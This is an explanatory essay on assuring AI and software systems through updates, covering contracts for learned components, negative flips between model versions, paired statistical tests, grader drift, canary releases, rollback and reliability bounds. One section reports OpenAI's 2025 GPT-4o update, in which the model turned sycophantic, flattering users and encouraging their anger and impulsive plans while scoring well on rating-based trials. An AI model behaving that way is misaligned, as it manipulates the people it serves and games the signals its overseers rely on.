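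Reusing a component's evaluation across systems can save a lot of time. If a component takes 30 days to evaluate and ten systems use it, evaluating it separately for each system takes 300 days. It takes only 40 days to evaluate it once and then spend a day on each system confirming that the component's assumptions hold there.

ARCOS divided the work into generating evidence, curating it (collecting and organising it for people and programs to search) and assessing the argument. DesCert, from SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington, generates evidence during design, as engineers turn requirements into components with contracts and then into code. GE Aerospace and Galois built RACK, a curation tool. According to Vanderbilt University's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*, RACK links data from requirements tools, code repositories, design models and build systems in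 a single graph. An engineer could search it, for example, for braking requirements that have no test result for the current build.

For assessment, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues describe Clarissa, a set of tools for building and checking assurance cases by the stricter rules of Assurance 2.0. The tools include a systematic search for defeaters. In *Continuous Safety & Security Evidence Generation, Curation and Assurance Case Construction*, Shankar, Kim and colleagues (2024) use the Evidential Tool Bus to connect all three kinds of work.

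There appears to be no public, independent measurement of how much time or effort these tools save. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for new test and measurement to determine system risk* describes the programme's plan to measure progress over four years by testing the tools on progressively harder sets of software and documents. But DARPA's page gives no results, and neither does Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open*, which announces the website where the tools are available.

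The most specific figures come from GE Research (2022), which reported that recertifying a modest code change could take a year and cost $5 million when it announced its $10.5 million ARCOS project to reduce both. Lockheed Martin has since used a tool suite called ArcCert in pilot projects for two aviation standards. *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* describes "preliminary results" from production, but this is the company's account of its own tools. A convincing test would have two teams recertify the same change, one with the tools and one without, and would count the hours the first team spent preparing its models and contracts.

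### Guarantees that depend on the inputs

DARPA put learned components in a separate programme, Assured Autonomy, which it describes as seeking continual assurance during both design and operation (DARPA, 2020). In *Developing and Maintaining the Assurance of Software with Open-Source Components*, Karsai presents a tool, funded by the programme, that tracks dependencies between design models, code, tests and assurance arguments.

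Learned components are harder to fit into contracts. If the vision task never takes more than 5.5 ms, the control task always meets its deadline. The image model's makers can't guarantee anything so definite about detection. At best, they can guarantee that the model detects 99% of people in pictures like the ones they tested it on. This guarantee is statistical and holds only for a stated input distribution, meaning which inputs occur and how often.

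Suppose 95% of the test pictures came from well-lit aisles, where the model detects 99.5% of people, and 5% came from dim ones, where it detects 89.5%:

0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 89.5% = 99%

The team responsible for planning routes then finds a shorter way through the warehouse, and half the pictures now come from dim aisles:

0.5 × 99.5% + 0.5 × 89.5% = 94.5%

The model now misses 5.5 people in 100 instead of 1, although its weights, camera and software have not changed. The route planner works as its team intended, and its tests don't involve people.

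A contract could limit the share of pictures from dim aisles to 5%. A separate guarantee for each level of lighting would be better, because everyone, including the route planners, could then see the 89.5%. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, favour contracts of this kind. They want each learned component to come with stated operating conditions, a response time and a measure of its uncertainty, and to output "unknown" when its assumptions fail. They also want teams to update the contract along with the model and its training data.

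Their paper is a research agenda. They regard a contract as a record of what engineers expect of a learned component, not as a formal guarantee. A model that has never seen a dim aisle can give a wrong answer there with high confidence, so the "unknown" output may be missing when the vehicle most needs it. That is one reason to add a separate monitor.

Statistical guarantees also weaken as engineers combine them. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) extends contracts to requirements that only need to hold with a certain probability. The simplest way to combine such requirements is to add up the chances of failure. If detection fails 1% of the time and the controller is late 0.5% of the time, the chance of either happening is at most 1.5%, whether or not the failures are related. This method is safe but soon becomes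 useless as a system grows. With 20 parts that each work 99% of the time, it guarantees only an 80% chance that all of them work at once.

Multiplying failure rates can make backups look far safer than they are. Suppose the controller brakes if any of three consecutive pictures shows a person. If the model misses 1% of people and the misses are independent, it will miss the same person in all three pictures one time in a million. But the pictures are taken 10 ms apart and are almost identical, so if the model misses a worker in the first, it will probably miss them in the other two as well. Like the failures of the three flight computers, these misses are not independent, and the true rate could be close to 1%.

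### Calculating a safety score for the whole

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Zhao tries to automate how assurance from many subsystems is combined. The goal is a "living" safety case that software keeps current whenever a team changes its data or models. Each piece of evidence becomes a record with six fields: the property, a description, the measurement method, the score, the test conditions, and a link to the logs with a hash of the tested file.

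Zhao's composition calculus is a set of rules for calculating new records from old ones. Some rules carry a score through a change, such as merging two datasets, and others combine the scores of parts that work side by side. Still others make one claim depend on another. For example, a performance score counts only if the training log shows that the model's error had settled at a low level.

The single case study is a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Its knowledge base has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95. A team adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80, and the rule takes the average weighted by the number of documents:

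(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92

This is correct for the documents, but whether it holds for the chatbot depends on what people ask. People often add documents because users want to know about something new. If half the questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy of the material behind the answers is 0.875. The merged collection may also contain documents that contradict each other, which neither original score would reflect. In the case study, the chatbot later goes into service with a factual error rate of 2%, and no rule connects that figure to the 0.92.

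For two models that vote on an answer, Zhao suggests a "conservative" rule that takes the lower score, so robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. This can be too optimistic if both models must agree before the pair gives an answer. If one model gets 80 of 100 attacked pictures right and the other gets 60, they may both be right on only 40, so the pair's score could be as low as 0.4. Zhao notes that other voting schemes may need other rules, but someone has to know which rule is valid for each system, and software can't determine that from the scores.

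The calculus also doesn't remove the need for new tests when a change creates a new kind of risk. Zhao gives the example of training a model on a dataset that contains no personal information. Training creates the risk that the model memorises its data, and scoring that risk requires attacking the finished model.

Zhao argues that the work needed for each check depends on the size of the change, because the software reuses stored results for everything the change can't affect. This would meet the Software Engineering Institute's demand for "bounded" re-assurance. But Zhao counts only the steps needed to search the records, a search that takes seconds, and leaves out the time needed to rerun the evaluations. A new base model would affect nearly every record in the chatbot's safety case. Zhao calls the case study a proof of concept and reports no measured saving in time or effort.

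In the last stage of the case study, the software responds automatically to live results. The chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, probably because users have started asking about topics that the knowledge base covers poorly. The safety policy requires an alert above 3% and a return to the previous version above 4%, so the software restores that version. The previous version would get the same unfamiliar questions, quite possibly with fewer documents to answer them from.

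## Comparing a new model version with the old one

Going back to a previous version helps only if that version handled the failing cases better, and an average score can't show whether it did. Suppose the makers of the warehouse vehicle test two versions of the image model on the same 1,000 pictures. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 920, a gain of two percentage points. Comparing the answers picture by picture shows where the gain came from:

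| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The new version fixes 60 of the old errors but gets 40 cases wrong that the old version handled correctly. These cases are called negative flips, and they account for half of the new version's 80 errors. If the fixed errors were needless braking in empty aisles and the negative flips are failures to detect crouching workers, the vehicle makes fewer errors but is more dangerous. Warehouse staff may also have learned to be careful where the old version was weak, but they don't know about the new errors.

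*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that flip this way, here 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by only the cases that the old version got right, which gives 40 ÷ 900, or 4.4%. The two rates can differ a lot when the old version was often wrong, so a published rate is hard to interpret unless its denominator is stated.

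Sheng and Lu measured flips in real updates of small language models released between 2023 and 2025. These are some of their results:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Old correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School maths | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple choice | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Multiple choice | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
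| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Competition maths | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

Some of the lost multiple-choice answers were probably lucky guesses, because the old models got fewer than half the questions right and had to answer without reasoning first. Even so, Gemma lost a quarter of its correct answers while its score rose by 14 points. In multiple choice, the flips were largely cases on which the old version had been unsure, but this was much less true for maths and code.

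### Testing with the changed cases

The versions did equally well on 900 of the 1,000 pictures, so those pictures give no information about which version is better. The other 100 do. If the versions were equally good, each changed picture would be as likely to be a repair as a negative flip, like the toss of a coin. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar proposed a test based on this idea:

(60 − 40)² ÷ (60 + 40) = 4

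A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the improvement just passes. An exact coin-toss calculation gives a 5.7% chance of a split at least this uneven, which is slightly too high to be significant at that level. Ignoring the pairing and treating the scores as coming from two separate sets of pictures would give a figure of about 12%.

The number of changed cases also determines how small a difference the test can find. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) derives an approximation from the share of cases that changed:

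smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(share changed ÷ number of cases)

The factor of 2.8 is for a test at the 5% level with 80% power, which detects a real difference of the size the formula gives four times out of five. For the vehicle, that size is 2.8 × √(0.1 ÷ 1,000), or 2.8 points. The makers would need nearly 2,000 pictures to detect a 2-point difference as reliably.

Public rankings of language models often fall short of this standard. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) checked 40 pairs of models on one leaderboard and found that 11 of the differences were too small to establish with the number of questions used. On a test of 12,032 questions, the same was true of 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours in the top ten. That number rose to 6 after Kotawala corrected for models' tendency to get questions on the same subject right or wrong together.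 The vehicle's makers have a similar problem if their 1,000 pictures come from a few minutes of video.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which checks only whether the new version is worse. With 60 repairs and 40 negative flips, the test would not flag the new version, which is correct as far as average performance goes. But the counts don't show that the 40 negative flips are all crouching workers. Someone has to look at the 40 pictures to find that out, which might take an hour.

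### Training the new version to keep old answers

Ordinary training reduces the total number of mistakes, so it can give up one correct answer to gain two others. Developers can discourage this by adding a penalty for disagreeing with the old version:

training error = mistakes on the data + λ × disagreement with the old version

Training a model to imitate another in this way is called distillation. The factor λ sets how much the imitation counts. Training is ordinary if λ is zero, but if it is very large, the new version copies the old one, including its mistakes, so there are no negative flips and no repairs. Suppose a moderate value halved both numbers in the example, leaving 20 negative flips and 30 repairs. The new version would get 910 pictures right instead of 920, losing one percentage point of accuracy but avoiding 20 new errors. That could easily be worthwhile for a vehicle that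 brakes for people.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2021) made reducing negative flips an explicit goal of training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes later work. One group restated the task as finding the most accurate model whose negative flip rate stays below a fixed limit, then approximated that limit with a distillation penalty. Others used ensembles, in which several models answer together. An ensemble probably helps because two training runs often differ at random on borderline cases, and averaging reduces these differences. It also multiplies the computing time, so two image models that take 4 ms each would need 8 ms, more than the 5.5 ms that the vehicle's timing contract allows.

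*RAGFlip* (2026) summarises a 2024 method that needs less computation and sets each of the model's weights between its old and new values. This reduced negative flips while keeping gains from the update, but it requires each weight in one version to have a counterpart in the other. For language models, Sheng and Lu cite another 2024 method that trains a small adapter to make the new version more compatible with the old.

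More recent work deals with particular causes of flips. When an image classifier learns new categories, the margins around the old ones shrink, so it may misclassify pictures it used to get right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) keeps these margins wider, but the model may then learn the new categories less well. If the vehicle's model had just learned to recognise forklifts, the makers would need to check that it recognised them well enough. *Multimodal Abstention* covers models that learn to decline unanswerable questions and may then start declining questions they used to answer correctly. It sets the threshold for declining by measuring how many correct answers are lost.

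Most product makers can't use any of these training methods on a model they rent from a supplier, but they can sometimes keep both versions running and choose between them. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version, judging the risk by how differently the two versions scored the same text. On one coding test, this repaired 5 of 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. On another, it repaired 31% of the flips with no overall gain. On school maths, it repaired 27% but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because sending a request back also gives up any improvement in the new version's answer. Sheng and Lu chose the risk measure for each test after seeing the results, so a team that had to choose in advance would probably do worse. Their risk measures also need the models' internal probabilities, which many suppliers don't provide.

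Comparing two versions on ordinary test cases can miss a loss of security. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) identifies robustness negative flips, in which the new version fails against an attack that the old version withstood. For example, both versions might detect a worker in a normal picture, but only the old one might detect her after an attacker alters the picture. Developers would find this only by rerunning the attacks as well as the ordinary tests.

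### Faults too small for ordinary tests

The misrouting bug in Anthropic's 2025 incident at first affected 0.8% of requests. If it turned half of those from passes into failures, which is an illustrative guess, a 90% pass rate would fall by 0.4 points, to 89.6%.

Now suppose engineers test each version on its own random sample of requests. The number of cases they need per version, for 80% power at the 5% level, is:

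2.8² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.896 × 0.104) ÷ 0.004² ≈ 90,000

The two products in the bracket measure how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the drop, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many cases. Testing both versions takes 180,000 answers in total. Grading them by hand at one a minute would take 3,000 hours, which is impractical for a team that releases every week.

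Giving both versions the same requests reduces the number, but how far depends on how many results change for other reasons:

| Test design | Drop in pass rate | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random requests | 0.4 points | 90,000 per version |
| Same requests, 10% of results change | 0.4 points | 49,000 |
| Same requests, 2% of results change | 0.4 points | 9,800 |
| Same requests, only the fault changes results | 0.4 points | 2,000 |
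| Separate requests, all sent through the faulty part | 50 points | About 20 per version |

The 10% row is realistic for language models. Kübler and colleagues report about 10% when comparing a model before and after engineers optimise it to run faster. The saving is similar in Kotawala's leaderboard data, where paired tests need a median of 2.15 times fewer cases than the standard formula for separate samples requires.

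The last row shows the benefit of testing the changed part directly. If every test request goes through the faulty servers, the pass rate there is 40% instead of 90%, and 20 cases per version are plenty. But this requires knowing which part to test. An engineer who suspected the routing could have found the fault within minutes by deliberately sending ordinary requests to the wrong servers. A team should therefore run small targeted tests on everything a change is known to affect, and keep the large general test for faults nobody anticipated.

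Paired tests can detect small losses in accuracy. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 that did some calculations at lower precision, and its accuracy fell by 0.79%. When the two versions' results were treated as separate, the drop looked like noise. In the paired test, the chance of seeing such strong evidence of a loss was less than 1 in 50,000 if the versions were equally good. With enough questions, the method could confirm drops as small as 0.3%. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons of compressed models with the originals routinely use too few cases.

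A team can also plan too few cases for the comparison. Kotawala worked through an example that needed 1,028 paired cases. Three of the five formulas and software tools he tried led to an answer of 515 if the user applied a common textbook correction for pairing. The correction doesn't fit the number these tools return, though the tools themselves work correctly. A team that made this mistake would believe it had an 80% chance of detecting the fault, when the chance was about 50%.

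### Answers that vary from run to run

A paired test works best when the same version gives the same result every time, but language models often give different results. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) explains that answers can change with the hardware or with the other requests in the same batch, even when the model is set to always pick the most probable token.

If each of 1,000 test cases passes at random 90% of the time, testing the same version twice will produce about 90 apparent negative flips (0.9 × 0.1 × 1,000). A team should therefore first compare the old version against itself and use the number of flips as a baseline. A rule that blocks any release with a single negative flip would block nearly every release, including one identical to the version already in service.

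Asking each question several times also makes it possible to detect smaller differences between the versions. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. The rest of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and repeating the same ones doesn't reduce it.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the problem to flaky tests, which pass and fail at random in conventional software. It recommends checking properties that should hold for every answer instead of comparing exact text. For example, a refund should never exceed the price paid, however the model words its reply. Testers can also check how two answers relate. If they flip a warehouse picture left to right, the vehicle's model should still detect the person, and nobody has to label the flipped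 picture. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) similarly recommends that regression tests check for consistent behaviour. These checks take little effort and give clear results, but they cover only properties that someone has thought to specify, so a polite, well-formed answer may pass them all and still be wrong.

### Graders that change too

When a simple rule can't mark an answer, many teams use another language model as the grader. Updating the grader can raise or lower the scores of answers that haven't changed. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning proposals. Qwen became more lenient. Gemma became stricter on specially written examples, but the effect was weaker on the actual proposals.

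The third model, Mistral, became more lenient on average, but 93% of its scores were the same value, so the average was a poor guide to which proposals it rated highest. After the update, 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were different, so a research group that used it to choose which projects to fund would have funded mostly different ones.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that upgrading a grader to a newer version shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate. Switching to a larger or newer grader isn't a dependable fix either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared graders of increasing size and successive releases of another model, and only the step from the smallest size to the next gave a robust improvement. Using several graders added little when they made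 the same mistakes.

The simplest precaution is to use the same grader for both versions of the product. If the grader has to change, the team can use the new grader to regrade the old version's answers. Suppose the old version scored 90% with the old grader, and the new version scores 92% with the new one. If the old version's answers score 93% with the new grader, the product has got one percentage point worse, and the new grader scores more generously than the old one.

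Rescoring a small fixed set of answers can reveal many changes in a grader before they affect a decision. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rescoring 20 essays caught four of the five shifts. Zhang and Yang propose a larger check of about 200 calls to the grader. The grader's instructions also need a version record. *Who Drifted* (2026), which tries to separate changes in a system from changes in its grader, simulates one kind of grader change by giving the same model a stricter prompt.

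### Choosing which tests to rerun

A team that can't run every test after every change has to choose which ones to run. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small frozen set of tests that covers the most important tasks and past failures. The set runs automatically whenever the model version, the prompts, the ranking of retrieved documents or a large part of the document collection changes. This is a sensible minimum, but none of Anthropic's three bugs in August 2025 came from any of these changes.

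Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping test cases that are unlikely to flip, since they take compute to run and provide almost no information about whether the model has got worse. They cut one large test nearly in half while keeping most of the cases that flipped. This is reasonable for small changes such as compression, but riskier after retraining, which may flip cases that nobody expected to change. A safety team would also want to keep some cases however rarely they fail, such as a worker standing in plain view.

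Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, select groups of tests, which they call slices. Their example is a coding agent that fixes real software problems, tested on 500 of them. The method has four steps:

1. Run all the tests on the old version, and group those in which the agent worked in a similar way and mostly succeeded or mostly failed.
2. Run one to four tests from each group on the new version.
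3. Use the results and the agent's logs to estimate which groups have got worse.
4. Run the rest of the tests in those groups first.

When the agent's model changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the share of problems it solved rose from 71.4% to 76.8%, but 7 of the 52 groups got worse. A revision of the prompt mainly changed the instructions for submitting finished work, which most engineers would probably have considered a minor edit, but it lowered the overall rate from 56.4% to 50.6%, and 28 groups got worse.

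For all four changes that Muse and colleagues tried, the method found groups that had worsened sooner than a random order did. Random order is an easy standard to beat, though, and they ran the comparison on sets in which half the groups had worsened, a larger share than in three of the four original sets. They also counted a group as worse if its failure rate rose at all, and some groups had as few as five tests, so one unlucky run was enough to make such a group count as worse.

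### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It published no measurements of how much each change contributed.

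Before OpenAI launched the update, the evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. The small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' concerns against the favourable results, and it decided to launch the update.

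The trial with users was weaker evidence than it seemed. One of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. A model that learns to please people will do well on a test of whether people are pleased. A paired comparison would have had the same flaw, because it would have counted a flattering answer with a thumbs-up as a repair.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter statement, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the faulty version could have reached many people even in four days.

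OpenAI has since changed its release process so that problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch as other safety problems do. It has committed to blocking launches based on indirect measures or testers' judgement, even when the trial with users looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early.

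OpenAI doesn't say how many testers must object, or how strongly, before the new rule stops a launch. Experienced testers will feel that something is off about many harmless updates, and a team under pressure to release can easily find a reason to discount that feeling. One workable approach is to treat each objection as a defeater, the recorded kind of doubt described earlier, and to require a test that resolves it before the launch. In April 2025, that would have meant writing a test for sycophancy while the old version was still in service.

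## Releasing in stages and learning from operation

Users do things that nobody thought to test, so large services usually let a small group try a new version before everyone gets it. A staged release typically goes like this:

1. Employees use the new version in their own work.
2. The new version takes a small share of real traffic, say 1%. This is the canary release.
3. If all goes well, the share rises to 10%, then 50%, then 100%, with a wait at each step.
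4. If something goes wrong, the engineers roll back, which means returning everyone to the old version.

A stopping rule states which measurements can halt a release and how bad they must be. The best time to write it is before the release starts, because people who have worked on a version for weeks can usually find a reason to continue.

Error rates also change for reasons unrelated to a release, such as evening peaks in traffic. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how engineers at Netflix and elsewhere account for this by running the canary as a controlled experiment. They randomly assign some users to the new version and others to a copy of the old one, then compare the two groups over the same period.

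In the warehouse, a canary might be one vehicle out of twenty. This limits how many people a braking fault can endanger, but it doesn't make the fault any less dangerous to them. A film service can tolerate a few failed plays while it discovers a fault, but the vehicle's makers need good evidence about the brakes before the canary starts.

### What an hour of canary traffic can find

A service that handles 1,000 requests a second and sends 1% of them to the canary gives the new version 10 requests a second, or 36,000 an hour. If a fault strikes once in 100,000 requests, the chance that it appears at least once in the first hour is:

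1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^36,000 ≈ 30%

So about seven times in ten, the first hour shows nothing at all.

| Share of traffic | Requests per hour | Chance that the fault appears in the first hour | Time needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36,000 | 30% | 8.3 hours |
| 10% | 360,000 | 97% | 50 minutes |
| 100% | 3.6 million | Almost certain | 5 minutes |

Even if the fault appears, it may go unnoticed. If 0.1% of requests fail for ordinary reasons, the canary already produces about 36 failures an hour, and one more will stand out only if it looks different from the rest.

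Canary releases are much better at containing common faults than rare ones. If a service handles 1,000 requests per second, a fault breaks one request in ten, and the team takes half an hour to stop the release, 1,800 requests fail when the release receives 1% of traffic, compared with 180,000 at full traffic.

The calculation assumes that canary requests resemble all other requests. A canary that runs on a Tuesday morning won't reveal a fault in the month-end accounts, however many requests it handles. A canary also can't reveal harm that depends on a later change, as with Anthropic's misrouting bug.

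### Checking a test too often

A team might use an ordinary significance test at the 5% level to decide whether the canary is doing worse than the control group. If the two versions are identical, a single test raises a false alarm 5% of the time. But a team that wants to catch a bad release quickly will test every minute and stop at the first significant result, so each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests, the risk of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests on accumulating data reuse the earlier data, so the risk grows more slowly than that, but it keeps growing.

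Lindon and colleagues, whose own developers had fallen into this habit, simulated its effect. They generated two identical streams of data 100 times and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs, while the sequential test they propose raised none.

A sequential test stays valid however often anyone looks at the results, because it divides a fixed allowance for false alarms among all possible looks. The simplest version divides the allowance in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of observations so far. With a total of 5%, the first look gets 3.04%, the second 0.76%, and the third 0.34%. The shares shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 5%, even if the test runs forever.

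Netflix uses a more efficient formula. For each version, the software draws a curve showing what share of films started within one second, two seconds and so on, and puts a band around the curve to allow for chance. For a test that the team runs only once, the band extends this far above and below the curve:

√(ln(2 ÷ α) ÷ 2n)

Here α is the allowance for false alarms. For a test that the team can check at any time, the distance is:

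0.85 × √((ln ln(e × n) + 0.8 × ln(1612 ÷ α)) ÷ n)

After 1,000 observations with α at 5%, the first formula gives 4.3 percentage points and the second gives 8.7. Allowing checks at any time therefore makes the result about half as precise.

If the two versions' bands separate anywhere, the versions differ, and the software alerts the developers. If the bands are so narrow that any difference must be smaller than a tolerance the developers chose, the new version passes. Otherwise the test continues, up to a maximum length that the team can calculate beforehand. Comparing whole curves also catches faults that an average hides. For example, a new version might leave the average wait unchanged while making a few customers with slow connections, who are the most likely to give up, wait far longer.

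In one Netflix canary, the sequential test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped films from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Netflix chose which cases to publish, and its service has an enormous number of users. Data from a rarely used device arrive so slowly that viewing habits may change during the test, which would break one of the method's assumptions for counts of events such as successful starts.

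Later that year, *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reported a way to shorten canary tests further. The method adjusts statistically for differences between the devices, so less of the variation looks like chance.

Small losses of quality still take a long time to find. If a fault lowers a model's pass rate by 0.4 percentage points and each version gets 10 requests a second, the Netflix formula needs about 2.1 million requests per version, or 58 hours. A test designed for pass-or-fail results would need fewer, but either kind needs someone to mark the answers. When the warehouse camera misses a worker, it reports an empty aisle and the canary's error count stays at zero, whereas a film that doesn't start sends a clear signal within seconds.

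### What rollback leaves behind

Rollback can be nearly instant if the old version is still running, although OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o. Even a fast rollback only changes which version handles later requests.

Rolling back to the old version does not change data that the new version has written. If the vehicle's new image model spent a week labelling pictures of workers as "no person", those labels remain in the warehouse's records after the rollback. The makers may then retrain on those records and teach a later version the same mistake.

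Other models may already have learned from the bad data. A route planner retrained on that week's records could predict that a busy aisle is usually empty and send more vehicles down it. The planner has its own version number and team, so rolling back the camera model doesn't change it, and people may not think to check it.

Some actions are impossible to reverse. A customer-service agent may have paid refunds, sent emails or deleted files before anyone halted the release.

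The old version may also no longer work. It might be unable to read files that the new version saved in a different format, or a supplier might have withdrawn the AI model it used. If the update fixed a security hole, restoring the old version reopens it, and by then attackers may have worked out from the update where the hole was.

Teams can prepare for most of this. If every stored record includes the version that produced it, engineers can find and remove the week's bad labels. Teams can also keep data in a format that both versions can read until the new release is stable, and require a person's approval for irreversible actions during the canary. They should rehearse the rollback with realistic data, since a test on an empty database would miss most of these problems.

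### What a clean record proves

Once a release has reached everyone, its operating record becomes evidence too. The usual unit is a demand, an occasion on which the system has to do its job, such as a person standing in the vehicle's path. If each demand independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of getting through n demands without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

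(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the vehicle has stopped for 1,000 people without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. If the true failure rate were any higher, 1,000 stops without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.3%.

The canary handled 36,000 requests in its first hour without a failure. By this measure, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 12,000 requests, so a fault eight times as common as the one in the example could still be present.

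The bound holds only if the demands are independent and represent future use. If the same worker crosses the same well-lit corner 1,000 times, the record is weak evidence about other people or corners. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and its companion, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), develop cautious methods for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. Someone must also notice every failure, because a record can show no failures when nobody was checking for them.

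In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli conclude that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability required of the most critical systems. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take, on average, 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

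The requirement is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a rate of one failure per billion hours still gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, so the overall risk is higher.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the returns diminish. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults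 each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

A large web service can collect evidence much faster than an aircraft. At 1,000 requests a second, it handles about 600 million a week, and a week without failures would bound the failure rate at about one in 200 million requests. This helps with failures a computer can detect, such as crashes, but not with mistakes in chatbot answers that a person would have to find, because nobody checks 600 million answers.

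Opinions differ on how far it is useful to quantify software reliability. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, slides on joint work with Littlewood, says that engineers can test for failure rates down to about one in 1,000 but that lower rates are "notoriously hard" to quantify. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all such cases. He worries that standards will therefore not require it, and that teams that only follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk.

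### How much of the record a new version inherits

If the warehouse's twenty vehicles each stop for 50 people a day, they face 7,000 demands a week. If one version ran for a year without a failure, the bound would fall to about one in 120,000. If a new version were released every week and the record restarted each time, the bound would never fall below about one in 2,300.

Even a small repair can introduce a new fault, so carrying over the whole operating record after an update is unsafe, though discarding it seems wasteful when only a few lines have changed. Littlewood and Strigini describe the possible harm from a bad fix as unbounded, and see no way to gain confidence in a fix other than running the software for a long time afterwards.

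Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, look for a position between these extremes. They assume that the old and new systems do the same job in the same environment, and that the demands in the trial are independent and represent real use. An assessor then states two beliefs, for example:

- There is a 99% chance that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000.
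- There is a 90% chance that the new system is no worse than the old one.

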